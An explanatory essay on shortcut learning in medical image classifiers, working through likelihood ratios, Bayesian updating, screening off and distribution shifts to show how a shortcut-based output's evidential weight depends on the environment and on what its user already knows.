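# Shortcut-dependent models and reliability relative to an environment

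## What a shortcut is and what it means for a model to be reliable

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature of the input that predicts the right answer in a model's training data through a correlation that need not hold elsewhere. The usual example is a hospital's marker on an X-ray. Suppose one hospital contributes most of the pneumonia cases in a collection of chest X-rays, and its technicians place a small metal token in the corner of each image. A model can score well at detecting pneumonia by looking for the token. Its answers will mostly be right as long as the token and the disease occur together, but other hospitals may use a different token or none.

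Whether anyone should believe a shortcut-dependent model's answers is partly a question about probability, but also one for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. One influential school of epistemology ties justification to reliability, and such a model can be reliable in one environment and unreliable in another.

### How training selects a feature

The models discussed here are mostly classifiers, programs that map each input (an X-ray, say) to one of a few labels (here "sick" or "healthy"). Developers collect cases whose labels they already know, and a training algorithm searches a large family of possible rules for assigning labels to find one that makes few mistakes on those cases. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) distinguishes two error rates. The training error is the share of the training cases that a rule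 gets wrong. The risk is the probability that the rule gets a new case from the whole population wrong. Developers can't compute the risk because they don't have the whole population, so they minimise the training error and hope that the risk will be low too.

The search selects features that lower the training error, regardless of why they go with the label. The disease causes the cloudy patch in the lung, whereas the token is on the image because of where the patient went for treatment. Both lower the error, so both are candidates.

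Medicine has many examples. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes an algorithm that was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a work on detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists chest drains as a shortcut for identifying pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Drains treat that condition, so a model that relies on them finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health showed that models could "predict" from knee X-rays whether a patient abstained from beer or refried beans. Knees do not show what a person eats or drinks, so the models had evidently learned to use something else in the images that correlated with the patients' diets.

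A model can rely on the token even when the lung contains real signs of disease. One reason is that training tends to find simple patterns first, and the token is a simpler pattern than pneumonia. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a small neural network and an artificial task. Each input is a string of plus and minus ones. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, which a network can determine only by combining them. The third entry has no part in the true rule but usually matches the label. They trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to reduce its error on successive batches of cases.

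The network learns to use the third entry first, and exponentially fast. It then gets most cases right by a wide margin, which leaves little error to push it towards the true rule. When the third entry almost always matches the label, the trained network is right on nearly every case where the two agree and wrong on nearly every case where they disagree. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule had the third entry been uninformative. For weaker correlations, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network can eventually learn the true rule as well, though it keeps the shortcut. Similarly, in experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut became easier to learn as its correlation with the label grew stronger. These results lead us to expect heavy reliance on a strong shortcut, though they don't show that a large medical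 model must ignore the lungs.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the term "shortcut" its present use in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they applied it to several failures that researchers had been describing separately, under names such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect". They also tell a story about rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze, until experimenters found that the animals were smelling the paint.

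In a simple demonstration, researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. People use shape, but the network used location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between location and object.

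Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. Others use the word for the feature on which the rule depends, which is more convenient when the question is what an output tracks. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that the field still has no agreed formal definition. The causal definition quoted there counts a feature as a shortcut if its correlation with the label is non-causal, and therefore unreliable once the process that generates the data changes. This definition fits the chest drain example badly. The correlation has a causal explanation, because doctors insert the drain to treat a collapsed lung, but it still fails for patients who have not yet been treated.

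A probabilistic definition avoids that trouble. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a feature is "spurious" if it carries information about the label beyond what the core features carry during training, but not once the model is in use. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on both the training setting and the setting where the model is used. The same token can be a shortcut for a model that will be moved to another hospital and a harmless cue for a model that won't be moved. But the definition is rather strict, because it excludes correlations that weaken without disappearing. It also excludes correlations that reverse, which Müller and Berens (2026) use to illustrate the problem in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. The looser wording, a correlation that need not hold elsewhere, covers all of these cases.

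### Why an internal test cannot expose one

Developers set aside some of their labelled cases before training and test the model on them afterwards, rather than relying on the training error. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that, provided nobody has used the set-aside cases to choose the model, the success rate on them is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy on future cases from the same source. This test catches overfitting, where a model relies on accidental patterns in the training sample that do not recur in new cases.

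A shortcut is a different kind of fault, because the correlation behind it is real. The token accompanies pneumonia in the hospitals that supplied the training data, and it does so at the same rate, apart from chance variation, in the cases that the developers set aside. So a rule that depends on the token passes an internal test, which uses unseen cases from those hospitals, with the same score as a rule that is equally accurate there but depends on the lungs. A larger internal test only measures that score more precisely. Telling the rules apart requires cases where the token or the disease occurs without the other. An external test, on cases from other hospitals, may supply them. External testing exposed the shortcut in the pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues, the best-known medical example.

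The central guarantee of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when learning from examples works, has the same limit. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, presents the guarantee as a relation between three quantities: a margin of error, a small probability of failure that allows for an unrepresentative sample, and a number of training cases. Once the first two are fixed, some number of training cases is enough, provided the family of rules is not too rich. With at least that many cases, the method will return a rule whose risk is within the margin of the best rule in the family, except with the fixed probability of failure. One such method is to pick the rule with the fewest training errors.

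The guarantee holds for any distribution of cases, so nobody has to know the distribution in advance, but the distribution must stay the same. The training cases come from a population with its own correlations (the training distribution), and the guarantee concerns risk over that same population. A rule that depends on the token can therefore satisfy the guarantee completely, and may even be the best rule in the family. Grote and colleagues note that the theory provides no guarantee for a model used in a different distribution. They add that developers of deep neural networks often search families so rich that the theory is of little use even within the training distribution, which leaves them to rely mostly on the test on set-aside cases.

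A user in a different environment would also want the model to be robust, which Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, take to mean that its performance stays roughly stable when conditions change. They insist that a model is robust only to a certain kind of change, within a certain range, and with a tolerable loss of performance that depends on what the model is for.

### A model that reads a marker

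In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 200 have a certain disease and 800 do not. A marker appears on the X-rays of 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. A model outputs "sick" when the marker is on the image and "healthy" otherwise.

| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present, output "sick" | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Marker absent, output "healthy" | 20 | 720 | 740 |
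| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The example is simplified, since a real model would probably also use a little information from the lungs. But the strength of the correlation is plausible. Marker and disease agree in 900 of the 1,000 cases, and LaBonte and Muthukumar plot a training run with the same rate of agreement in which the shortcut dominates and the true signal stays suppressed.

StatPearls' *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy*, a reference article for clinicians, defines the standard measures of a diagnostic test, all of which can be calculated from the table. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients for whom the output is "sick", 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom the output is "healthy", 720 of 800, also 90%. Both describe how often the output is correct for patients whose condition is already known. A doctor who has only the output needs the predictive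 values instead. The positive predictive value is the share of "sick" outputs that are correct, 180 of 260, or about 69%. The negative predictive value is the share of "healthy" outputs that are correct, 720 of 740, or about 97%.

The likelihood ratio of an output is its probability when the condition is present divided by its probability when the condition is absent. For "sick" this is 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9. For "healthy" it is 0.1 divided by 0.9, about 0.11. An output with a ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. StatPearls points out that predictive values depend on how common the disease is, while likelihood ratios do not. That is true as long as the marker's frequencies among the sick and among the healthy do not change, but they can change when the model is used at a different hospital.

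Studies of medical models usually report another figure, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen sick patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with only two possible outputs can give both patients the same score, and *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) gives the usual rule, which is to resolve such ties at random. Here the sick patient has the marker and the healthy one lacks it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two tie with probability 0.18, and half of that is added to give an AUC of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, which would look respectable in a published study.

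The plain accuracy is also 90%, but a program that output "healthy" for every patient would be right 80% of the time.

### Reliability and justified belief

The philosophical view that bears most directly on such a model is process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified when the process that formed it yields mostly true beliefs. Alvin Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, arrived at it by comparing processes that seem to justify beliefs, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, with others that do not, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation. The first group produces mostly truths, and the second produces a large share of errors. He set no exact threshold and did not demand perfection; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) says only that the share of truths should presumably be quite a lot greater than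 one half. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable. Goldman did restrict the process, "with some hesitation", to events inside the believer's nervous system, so the theory must be extended slightly to cover a doctor who believes what a screen shows. The natural extension is to treat the doctor's reliance on the model as the process, and to count how often that reliance leads to a true belief. Goldman left open whether reliability depends on how often a process in fact succeeds or on how often it would succeed in other realistic circumstances, because people ordinarily assume that the two figures are about the same. With a shortcut they can differ widely, and philosophers have since distinguished local reliability, over the cases met in one limited environment, from global reliability, over all or most uses of a process.

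Suppose a doctor in the example hospital gets the output "sick" for a new patient's X-ray. In that hospital, "sick" outputs are correct about 69% of the time, and they are nine times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. But nothing in this patient's lungs contributed to the output. Is the output a reason to believe that the patient is sick?

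## What a shortcut-based output is evidence of while the correlation holds

The output is evidence that the patient is sick if the doctor knows only that the patient comes from this hospital. It then raises the probability of sickness from 20% to 69%. But a doctor who already knows about the marker and what it correlates with should not change their estimate.

### Bayes' rule and the weight of the output

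Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in a form that works for other patients too. It is simplest in odds. The odds of sickness are the probability that the patient is sick divided by the probability that the patient is healthy, here 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The rule is then:

odds after the output = odds before the output × likelihood ratio of the output

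This follows from the counts. Among patients with the output "sick", the odds of being sick are 200 × 0.9 to 800 × 0.1. This is the original 200/800 multiplied by 0.9/0.1, or 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%. The output "healthy" has a ratio of one ninth, which lowers the odds to 0.028 and the probability to 2.7%.

Deeks and Altman (2004) work through a similar case in *Diagnostic tests 4*, a short statistical note for doctors. Of 148 patients with obstructive airway disease, 42 had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 40 years. Of 144 patients without the disease, only 2 had. The likelihood ratio is about 20, which raises a 10% probability of disease to 69%. They repeat a rule of thumb that ratios above 10 or below 0.1 are strong evidence in most circumstances, so the marker's ratios of 9 and 0.11 fall just short.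 However, the smoking ratio depends heavily on the two heavy smokers without the disease, and its confidence interval runs from 5 to 83. A real hospital would have the same trouble estimating a marker's ratio from a small sample.

*Weight of Evidence*, by the statistician I. J. Good, defines the weight of a piece of evidence as the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds, so weights are added where the factors would be multiplied. Alan Turing, who worked with Good on wartime codebreaking, used the deciban, a tenth of a unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Good thought this was about the smallest weight that people can perceive. The output "sick" weighs 9.5 decibans in favour of sickness, and "healthy" weighs 9.5 against it. For a patient in the example, the output "sick" raises the log-odds of sickness from −6 to 3.5 decibans.

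The output is wrong for 100 of the 1,000 patients, and for them it moves the doctor's estimate away from the truth. But for a sick patient the average weight of evidence in favour of the truth is 0.9 × 9.5 − 0.1 × 9.5, or 7.6 decibans, and it is the same for a healthy patient. Turing pointed out to Good in 1941 that this average is never negative, and is zero only if every possible result has a likelihood ratio of 1. A doctor who knows the right ratios can therefore expect the model to help, whatever feature it uses.

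### Support without a causal link

Nothing in this calculation depends on why the marker goes with the disease. Good's derivation of the measure suggests that this is deliberate. It assumes that the weight of a piece of evidence depends only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Good could not see what else might be relevant. The derivation also assumes that the final probability depends only on that weight and the initial probability. Together, these assumptions imply that the weight is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. On this view, causes affect the weight of evidence only through the two probabilities of the evidence, which for the marker are 0.9 and 0.1 whatever produced them.

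The barometer is the standard example. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the mercury and soon after brings a storm. Neither the drop in the mercury nor the storm causes the other, but anyone who sees the mercury drop has good reason to expect a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses the case against the theory that a cause is simply whatever raises the probability of its effect. Wesley Salmon, in a history of theories of scientific explanation, uses it against the theory that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and other facts. Both objections work only because the reading supports the prediction.

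Doctors routinely use evidence like this. For example, nicotine stains on the fingers are evidence of lung cancer because smoking causes both. Evidence can also be a cause of the disease, as in Deeks and Altman's example, or an effect of it, as in most textbook cases, such as a fever.

In the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might give people both a craving for cigarettes and a tendency to develop the disease. His hypothesis lost, but Roche and Sober point out in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant* that the frequencies support the same estimates on either hypothesis. An insurer estimating a heavy smoker's risk of lung cancer could have used the same figure whichever hypothesis was true.

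### What the output adds for someone who knows the marker

Someone who has already measured the atmospheric pressure learns nothing more about the chance of a storm from a barometer reading. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this relation screening off. A fact C screens off A from E when P(E | A and C) = P(E | C), so anyone who knows C can ignore A when judging how probable E is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C typically screens off A from E when C is a common cause of both, as pressure is of the reading and the storm, or when C is the only link in a causal chain between them.

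The marker screens off the output from sickness:

P(sick | output, marker) = P(sick | marker)

Both sides equal 180/260 when the marker is present and 20/740 when it is absent. They are equal regardless of why the marker and the disease go together, because the output depends on the X-ray only through the marker. Among patients who all have the marker, the output is always the same, so it can't help separate the sick from the healthy.

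The equation also holds if the model misreads the marker on a random 5% of images. The model outputs "sick" for 86% of sick patients and 14% of healthy ones, a ratio of about 6.1, so a doctor who can't see the marker should raise the probability that the patient is sick from 20% to 61%. A doctor who can see it should still ignore the output, because misreadings are as common among the sick as among the healthy.

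Because the marker screens off the output from sickness, the output is useless to a doctor who has seen the marker, but it is still some evidence of sickness for a doctor who hasn't. Evidence doesn't always carry along a chain. For example, being a penguin is evidence of being a bird, and being a bird is evidence of being able to fly, but penguins can't fly. Roche and Sober cite a result showing that evidence does carry along the chain when the middle fact, whether present or absent, screens off the first from the last. The marker does this, so if the output is evidence of the marker, and the marker is evidence of sickness, then the output is evidence of sickness.

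A doctor may also know what the marker indicates without having looked at the corner of an X-ray. Suppose technicians in the hospital's chest ward put the marker on every image they take, and nobody else uses it. The 260 patients with the marker are the ward's patients. A doctor who works there and knows what share of its past patients were sick already gives a new patient odds of 2.25, a probability of 69%, before any model runs. If this doctor treats the output "sick" as new evidence and multiplies by 9 again, the odds become 20.25 and the probability 95%. But all of the ward's patients get that output, and only 69% of them are sick.

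The same mistake is at least as harmful on the other wards, where 20 of the 740 patients (2.7%) are sick. A doctor who knows this rate and then divides the odds by nine because the output is "healthy" gets a probability of 0.3%, and would expect about 2 cases among the 740 patients instead of the actual 20.

All this assumes the doctor knows how common the disease is on each ward. A newcomer who knows which ward a patient is on, but not that most patients there have the disease, can still learn from the output. The newcomer is then learning something about the hospital's statistics, and the right probability is still 69%.

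Good defines weight of evidence relative to background information, which makes its dependence on prior knowledge explicit. The joint weight of two facts is the weight of one plus the weight of the other given the first. Adding their separate weights is correct if the facts are independent both among the sick and among the healthy. The ward and the output are not, so their joint weight is 9.5 + 0 decibans, not 9.5 + 9.5. The likelihood ratio of 9 therefore depends on what the user knows as well as on the hospital. A radiologist who reads anonymous images from another building and never looks at the corners gets 9.5 decibans from the output, while the ward doctor gets none from the same output about the same patient. The ward doctor can't restore the output's value by ignoring what they know about the ward, because a person estimating a probability should use all the evidence they have. Rudolf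 Carnap called this rule the principle of total evidence.

### Redundancy in a hip-fracture model

Grote and colleagues note that a clinician usually forms a preliminary judgement without the model. The clinician then has to combine that judgement with the model's output. The two may not be independent, even though the clinician and the model worked separately, because both could have relied on the same facts.

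Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, measured how far this was true of a real model. They trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and it detected fractures in unseen X-rays from the same source with an AUC of 0.78. Networks could also predict many other facts from the images, including which scanner had taken them (an AUC of 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Most of these facts were correlated with fractures. The hospital's records of how it had handled each patient predicted fractures better than the images did, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the images to those records did not improve the predictions.

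They then tested the network on patients matched on these factors, pairing each X-ray that showed a fracture with the most similar one that didn't. With matching on age and sex, the AUC was 0.76, about the same as before. Adding weight for height, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding the hospital's handling of the patient, including the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, lowered it to 0.52, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58. This result comes very close to satisfying the screening-off equation, because among patients with the same recorded facts, the output gave little or no evidence of whether the hip was broken. The matched test included only 207 X-rays with fractures, so the network may still have made some small use of the bone.

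Some models pass this kind of test. When Badgeley and colleagues ran it on another hip-fracture model, by Gale and colleagues, the AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The test was weaker because they had fewer recorded facts to match on, but a model that depended mainly on age or sex would probably still have failed it. Gale's team had first trained a network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it, which removes much of what a model could use as a shortcut.

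Badgeley and colleagues simulated a clinician who overlooks the overlap by using Naive Bayes, which treats pieces of evidence as independent given the diagnosis. The patient and hospital records alone gave an AUC of 0.87. Combining them with the network's output raised it to 0.90, so the simulated clinician did better with the network than without it. A single model trained on everything together, which could allow for the overlap, reached 0.91. The simulated clinician's improvement seems slightly at odds with the result on matched patients. Perhaps the images contained finer detail about the patients than the records did.

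The small drop in AUC from 0.91 to 0.90 understates the harm from double counting, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Double counting turned a probability of 69% into 95% on the chest ward and 2.7% into 0.3% elsewhere. These are large errors for a doctor who needs the probabilities to decide whether to operate. The AUC stays at exactly 0.90 because every patient with the marker still ranks above every patient without it.

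Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it matters how a hospital uses the model. If the model makes the decision alone, it may as well use information about the scanner and the order's priority, and nobody needs to know that it does. If a radiologist combines the output with the patient's history, the radiologist can't tell how much of the output is "new evidence or redundant information".

### A model that also uses the lungs

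Many models probably combine a shortcut with real signs of disease. Suppose a second model in the example hospital uses both the marker and a cloudy patch in the lung. The patch appears on the X-rays of 70% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones (a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%), so its likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. Suppose too that among sick patients the patch is as common with the marker as without it, and that the same is true among healthy patients. The patch and the marker are then independent given disease status, so the likelihood ratio for the two together is the product of their separate ratios.

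| | Sick | Healthy | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and patch | 126 | 16 | 31.5 | 89% |
| Marker only | 54 | 64 | 3.4 | 46% |
| Patch only | 14 | 144 | 0.39 | 9% |
| Neither | 6 | 576 | 0.04 | 1% |

If the model displays the probability in the right-hand column, an output of 89% has a ratio of 9 × 3.5 = 31.5, which counts as strong evidence by the rule of thumb. The radiologist in the other building can use the full ratio to go from 20% to 89%. The ward doctor has already used the marker's ratio of 9, so the output adds only the patch's 3.5, which raises the probability from 69% to 89%. In decibans, the output is worth 15 to the radiologist and 5.4 to the ward doctor. If the ward doctor also applied the full 31.5, they would reach nearly 99% and expect about 2 healthy people among the 142 patients with both marker and patch, but there are 16.

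The independence assumption could easily fail. Chest ward patients without this disease may well have other lung conditions that cause cloudy patches. If 40% of them have a patch, the patch's ratio on the ward is only 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, and the combined ratio for the marker and patch is 15.75.

What a doctor can learn also depends on what the model displays. Suppose it shows only "sick" if the probability is above 50% and "healthy" otherwise. Then it outputs "sick" only for patients with both the marker and the patch. The ward doctor, whose patients all have the marker, can work out from the output whether there is a patch. A doctor on another ward, whose patients all lack the marker, sees "healthy" every time and learns nothing, although a patch would raise the probability for one of these patients from 2.7% to 9%. Deeks and Altman warn that forcing results into two categories may discard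 useful diagnostic information, as it does here. One remedy, which Badgeley and colleagues favour, is to give the model the patient's records as a separate input alongside the image, so that a clinician can see how much of a prediction came from each.

### Whether the output is about the disease

Many people would still object that the marker model's output is not really about the disease. Vandenburgh (2023) develops a version of this objection in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*. Vandenburgh's example is a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays partly by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, which differed between the collections that supplied the positive and negative training images. Vandenburgh compares beliefs based on this kind of model with a verdict in the Blue Bus case, an imaginary trial over a crash in which the only evidence against a bus company is that it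 operates 80% of the city's buses. That figure makes it likely that one of the company's buses caused the crash, but it has no direct connection with the crash itself.

The comparison fits some models better than others. The company would own 80% of the buses whichever company had caused the crash. The closest parallel in the example hospital is the program that outputs "healthy" for everyone, which is right 80% of the time although its output has a likelihood ratio of 1. Vandenburgh mentions a similar case, a disease so rare that a model can be right about nearly everyone just by seldom detecting it. The marker model is different because its output varies from patient to patient, and "sick" is nine times as common an output for sick patients as for healthy ones. The objection still has some force, because a "sick" output puts a patient into a group of 260, of whom 69% are sick, and doesn't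 help the doctor tell which ones.

Someone who complains that the output is not about the disease is right if they mean that it explains nothing. The output does not explain why the patient is sick, and the sickness explains the output only indirectly, by explaining why the patient is on the chest ward. But in this hospital the output does make sickness more probable for a user who doesn't know the marker. Vandenburgh does not claim otherwise, and allows that beliefs based on an accurate model may be justified while doubting that they amount to knowledge. The output also adds to what the radiologist in the other building knows, though not to what the ward doctor knows.

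Philosophers disagree about whether a missing explanation should lower anyone's confidence. Roche and Sober argue that it should not, because once a person knows an observation and how probable it makes a hypothesis, learning that the hypothesis would explain the observation does not change that probability. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, replies that an explanatory connection can itself confirm a hypothesis, even if only against a background of other opinions. Lange adds that opinions about what explains what are a special kind of background, because nobody could be an observer without some of them. This disagreement matters little for the marker as long as the doctor has the hospital's figures, because 180 of the 260 patients with the marker are sick, and learning why would not change that count.

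The reason for the correlation does matter for predicting the effects of a change. As Roche and Sober point out, persuading people to give up cigarettes should reduce lung cancer if smoking causes it, but not if Fisher's gene causes both. Likewise, if the hospital's technicians put the token on every X-ray, the model would output "sick" for all 1,000 patients, but nobody would fall ill as a result.

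## How the weight of the output changes when the correlation changes

If every X-ray had the token, the output "sick" would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Most changes between hospitals are less drastic, and some leave the ratio at 9. The effect depends on which underlying probability has changed.

### Prevalence shift

Suppose the model moves to a clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease, but the marker is still on the X-rays of 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. This is a prevalence shift, a change in how common the disease is but not in how often the marker appears among the sick or among the healthy. Of 1,000 patients, 45 of the 50 sick and 95 of the 950 healthy have the marker. A "sick" output is now correct for 45 of 140 patients, or 32%, instead of 69%.

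The likelihood ratio is still 9. A doctor who knows the clinic's prevalence starts from odds of 50/950, multiplies by 9 and gets the right answer, 32%. Only a doctor who carries over the old 69% gets the wrong answer. A model that displays probabilities makes the same mistake, because its training data had the old prevalence. Anyone who knows both prevalences can correct the displayed odds by dividing them by the old odds of sickness and multiplying by the new odds.

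Summary scores can also mislead. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives the example of a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. When the share of patients with the disease falls from half to a tenth, the Matthews correlation coefficient, a common score with a maximum of 1, falls from 0.70 to 0.56, even though the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

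*Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets for Label Distribution Shift* (2022) gives the standard definition of prevalence shift, in which the probability of the disease changes while the probability of each image given the disease status stays fixed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the disease given the image then changes too. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, instead hold the probability of the disease given the image fixed. That can't be right, since this probability fell from 69% to 32% at the clinic. Their experiments still fit the standard definition, because they simulated prevalence shifts by resampling sick and healthy cases in new proportions.

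Freiesleben and Grote illustrate this kind of shift with Covid-19, whose 2022 variants caused a dry cough and a loss of smell less often than the virus did in 2020. Because these symptoms became less common among infected people, the likelihood ratio of a cough changed. Even a genuine effect of a disease can therefore become weaker evidence of it. A shortcut is more vulnerable to such changes because its correlation with the disease isn't maintained by the disease's biology.

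### Covariate shift

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of disease given each input stays the same. New scanners and younger patients are the usual examples. Suppose the example hospital enlarges its chest ward until half of all X-rays carry the marker, while the share of patients who are sick stays at 69% in the ward and 2.7% elsewhere. A doctor who still takes a "sick" output to mean a 69% chance of disease is right. The likelihood ratio of that output has fallen to about 4, because 24% of healthy patients now have the marker, but the prevalence has risen to 36%, and the two changes cancel out.

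A hospital might also use a token unlike anything in the training data. If the model treated every image with the new token as unmarked, it would output "healthy" for everyone, and the output would be worthless. *OoD-Bench* (2021) calls the arrival of unfamiliar inputs "diversity shift", which *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes as a generalisation of covariate shift. *OoD-Bench* contrasts diversity shift with correlation shift, where the features are familiar but their correlation with the labels has changed. Most of the test datasets in the paper were dominated by one kind of shift, and most training methods meant to help with new data did better on one kind than the other.

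### Correlation shift

A correlation shift changes how often the marker accompanies the disease, which changes the likelihood ratio. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting the input into core features, whose frequencies given the label are the same in training and use, and spurious features, whose frequencies given the label differ.

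If technicians at another hospital put the token on half of all X-rays, regardless of who is ill, and the prevalence is the same as before, 100 of the 200 sick patients and 400 of the 800 healthy ones have it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a patient with the output "sick" has a 20% probability of being sick, equal to the prevalence. If the original frequencies are reversed instead, perhaps because the other hospital uses the token for routine check-ups, 20 sick patients and 720 healthy ones have it. The likelihood ratio is then 1/9, and a "sick" output lowers the probability of sickness from 20% to 2.7%.

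| Setting | Prevalence | Marker among the sick | Marker among the healthy | Ratio of "sick" | Probability of sickness after "sick" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example hospital | 20% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| Clinic with few cases | 5% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 32% |
| Enlarged chest ward | 36% | 96% | 24% | 4 | 69% |
| Marker on half of all images | 20% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Frequencies reversed | 20% | 10% | 90% | 1/9 | 2.7% |

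Reversal is the worst case for a doctor who trusts the output, since it is wrong for 900 of the 1,000 patients. A doctor who knew about the reversal would lose no evidence, because they could read "healthy" as a sign of sickness with a ratio of 9. For that doctor, the worst case is when the marker appears on half of the images of both sick and healthy patients, because the output then gives no evidence, even to someone who knows the hospital. Researchers use both cases as tests. According to *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026), the usual method is to train a model on data where a feature is strongly associated with the label, then evaluate it on balanced or counterfactual data that breaks the association.

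Real changes often combine several of these shifts. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) separates them for a fake-news detector tested on new topics. The average of the detector's sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't depend on prevalence, fell from 0.991 to 0.948, so its outputs lost some weight as evidence. But much of the collapse in its F1 score, which does depend on prevalence, came from a change in the proportion of fake articles and a decision threshold that no longer suited the data. A fall in a headline score therefore doesn't show how much weight the outputs have lost as evidence.

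### When the correlation breaks for only some patients

Correlations often weaken without disappearing. Suppose the example hospital starts to receive some of its X-rays from a second site, where the token is on half of all images regardless of disease. The prevalence is the same at both sites, and the doctor can't tell where an image came from. (A doctor who could tell would use a ratio of 9 for one site and 1 for the other.) Let k be the share of X-rays from the second site. The marker's frequency among the sick is then 0.9 for a share 1 − k of them and 0.5 for the rest, and its frequency among the healthy is 0.1 and 0.5 in the same shares. The likelihood ratio of "sick" is therefore:

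(0.9(1 − k) + 0.5k) / (0.1(1 − k) + 0.5k)

| k | Marker among the sick | Marker among the healthy | Ratio of "sick" | Weight in decibans | Probability of sickness after "sick" | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 69% | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 6.0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 3.7 | 37% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0.50 |

When a quarter of the cases come from the site where the correlation is broken (k = 0.25), the ratio falls by more than half, from 9 to 4. The high ratio depended mostly on the marker being rare among healthy patients. The new X-rays lower the marker's frequency among the sick by only a ninth, from 90% to 80%, but double its frequency among the healthy, from 10% to 20%. The combined ratio has to be calculated from the averaged frequencies; averaging the two sites' ratios instead would wrongly give 7.

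Stronger markers lose even more. A marker on 99% of sick patients' X-rays and 1% of healthy patients' has a ratio of 99, but if the correlation is broken in a quarter of cases, the ratio falls to 6.5. An almost perfect shortcut therefore ends up with nearly the same ratio as a good one. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026) reports something similar for detectors of faults in radio signals. Scores fell furthest under new conditions for the types of fault that had scored highest under the original ones. Part of this is arithmetic, since a detector's score can't fall much if it was already close to chance.

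A doctor's quoted probabilities can become harmful while the output is still evidence. Suppose the doctor doesn't notice the second site and goes on quoting 69% after "sick" and 2.7% after "healthy". The logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecasts, penalises the doctor by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Once k passes about 0.4, the doctor would score better by quoting 20% for every patient. The ratio at that point is still about 2.8, but the harm from overestimating it outweighs the benefit of the evidence. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves a related result for an artificial prediction task with continuous quantities. If the correlation changes far enough from its value in training, the trained predictor does worse than one that ignores the input.

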